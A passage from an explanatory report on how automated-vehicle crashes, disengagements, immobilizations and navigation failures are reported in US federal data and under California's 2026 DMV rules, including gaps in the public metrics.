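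*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity* found that rain and night-time were associated with more severe injuries when cars drove autonomously, but not significantly when people drove. The two studies' findings are compatible because one concerns where crashes occur and the other how severe they are. Neither study measures the risk per mile of driving in the rain.

More recent work on the federal reports has focused on crash type. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 automated-driving crashes. *Driving with Influence* examines 1,375 crashes, about half of them involving driver-assistance systems, for patterns by road type. It finds that collision type and the vehicles' movements before impact best distinguished driver-assistance systems from automated-driving systems.

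Researchers could search the written descriptions for work zones, but they would miss some. Companies named a police agency in a separate field for 512 of the crashes in Jang's data, yet in at least 237 of those the description did not mention the police. Companies may also leave out details that indicate a work zone, such as traffic cones.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, California also required companies testing automated cars to report annually how many miles they drove, and when and why the driving system disengaged, even if there was no crash. A disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that the test driver had to take control for safety. In a driverless car, it meant that someone or something had to switch the system off for safety.

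The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the latest reporting year, from December 2024 through November 2025, and that 4.2 million of those miles were driverless. Commercial service was exempt from disengagement reporting, so the reports omitted much of the driving that mattered most to the public. Waymo alone covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

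Companies had to explain each disengagement, so a researcher could search the reports for words such as "construction" or "rain", but the results would be hard to interpret. If a test driver takes over as the car heads for a closed lane, one company might blame construction and another a planning error. The reports also gave total mileage, not the distance driven in rain or past roadworks.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because each chooses where to test. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical driving systems that need a takeover once every 20,000 miles on ordinary roads and once every 100 miles in work zones.

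| | Work-zone miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 6 | about 16,700 |
| Company B | 2,000 | 25 | about 4,000 |

Company A's disengagement figure looks four times as good as company B's, although company B has learned far more about work zones. A company could also improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make testing more dangerous.

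On April 28, 2026, the DMV abolished disengagement reports and replaced them with four others:

- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone collects it or drives it, in person or remotely.
- **Hard braking.** The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must state the location and what kind of object the car reacted to.
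- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Total mileage.**

The new definitions are more precise, and all the reports except those on hard braking cover commercial service as well as testing. But some information is lost. A test driver who stops a car from entering a closed lane may not have to report it, because choosing the wrong path isn't necessarily a malfunction. Hard-braking reports could reveal cars that brake for harmless cones, but companies don't have to file them for driverless taxis in commercial service.

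### Stranded cars, remote help and missed destinations

Immobilization reports are the closest thing yet to a public measure of failed navigation. Each must state how long the car was stuck, what the company did to move it, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The California State Assembly's list of these details doesn't include the weather or whether the car was in a work zone.

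The definition also leaves out many long delays. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Under the new rules, a car that waited ten minutes for remote advice and then drove away by itself would not count as immobilized, because remote advice does not count as remote driving.

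| Navigation measure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Driverless miles by area | Waymo publishes them |
| Cars that a person had to collect or drive away | California now requires reports |
| Long stops after which the car drove on | Figures for particular events, such as the power cut |
| Requests for remote assistance | No regular figures; seven operators refused to give a US senator the rate |
| Trips that ended short of the destination | No regular figures |
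| Detours and the time they added | No regular figures |
| Hours when weather kept cars off the road | No regular figures |

Companies could calculate most of the missing figures from their trip records. A basic arrival rate would divide the trips that reached the requested address by all the trips passengers requested, including those the company refused because of weather or a closed road. Leaving out refused trips would let a company raise its arrival rate by withdrawing service, just as it can improve its crash rate by parking its cars in the rain. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. If one in 1,000 ended at the wrong place, more than 1,000 trips a month would fail, and the crash figures would include only those that also involved a crash.
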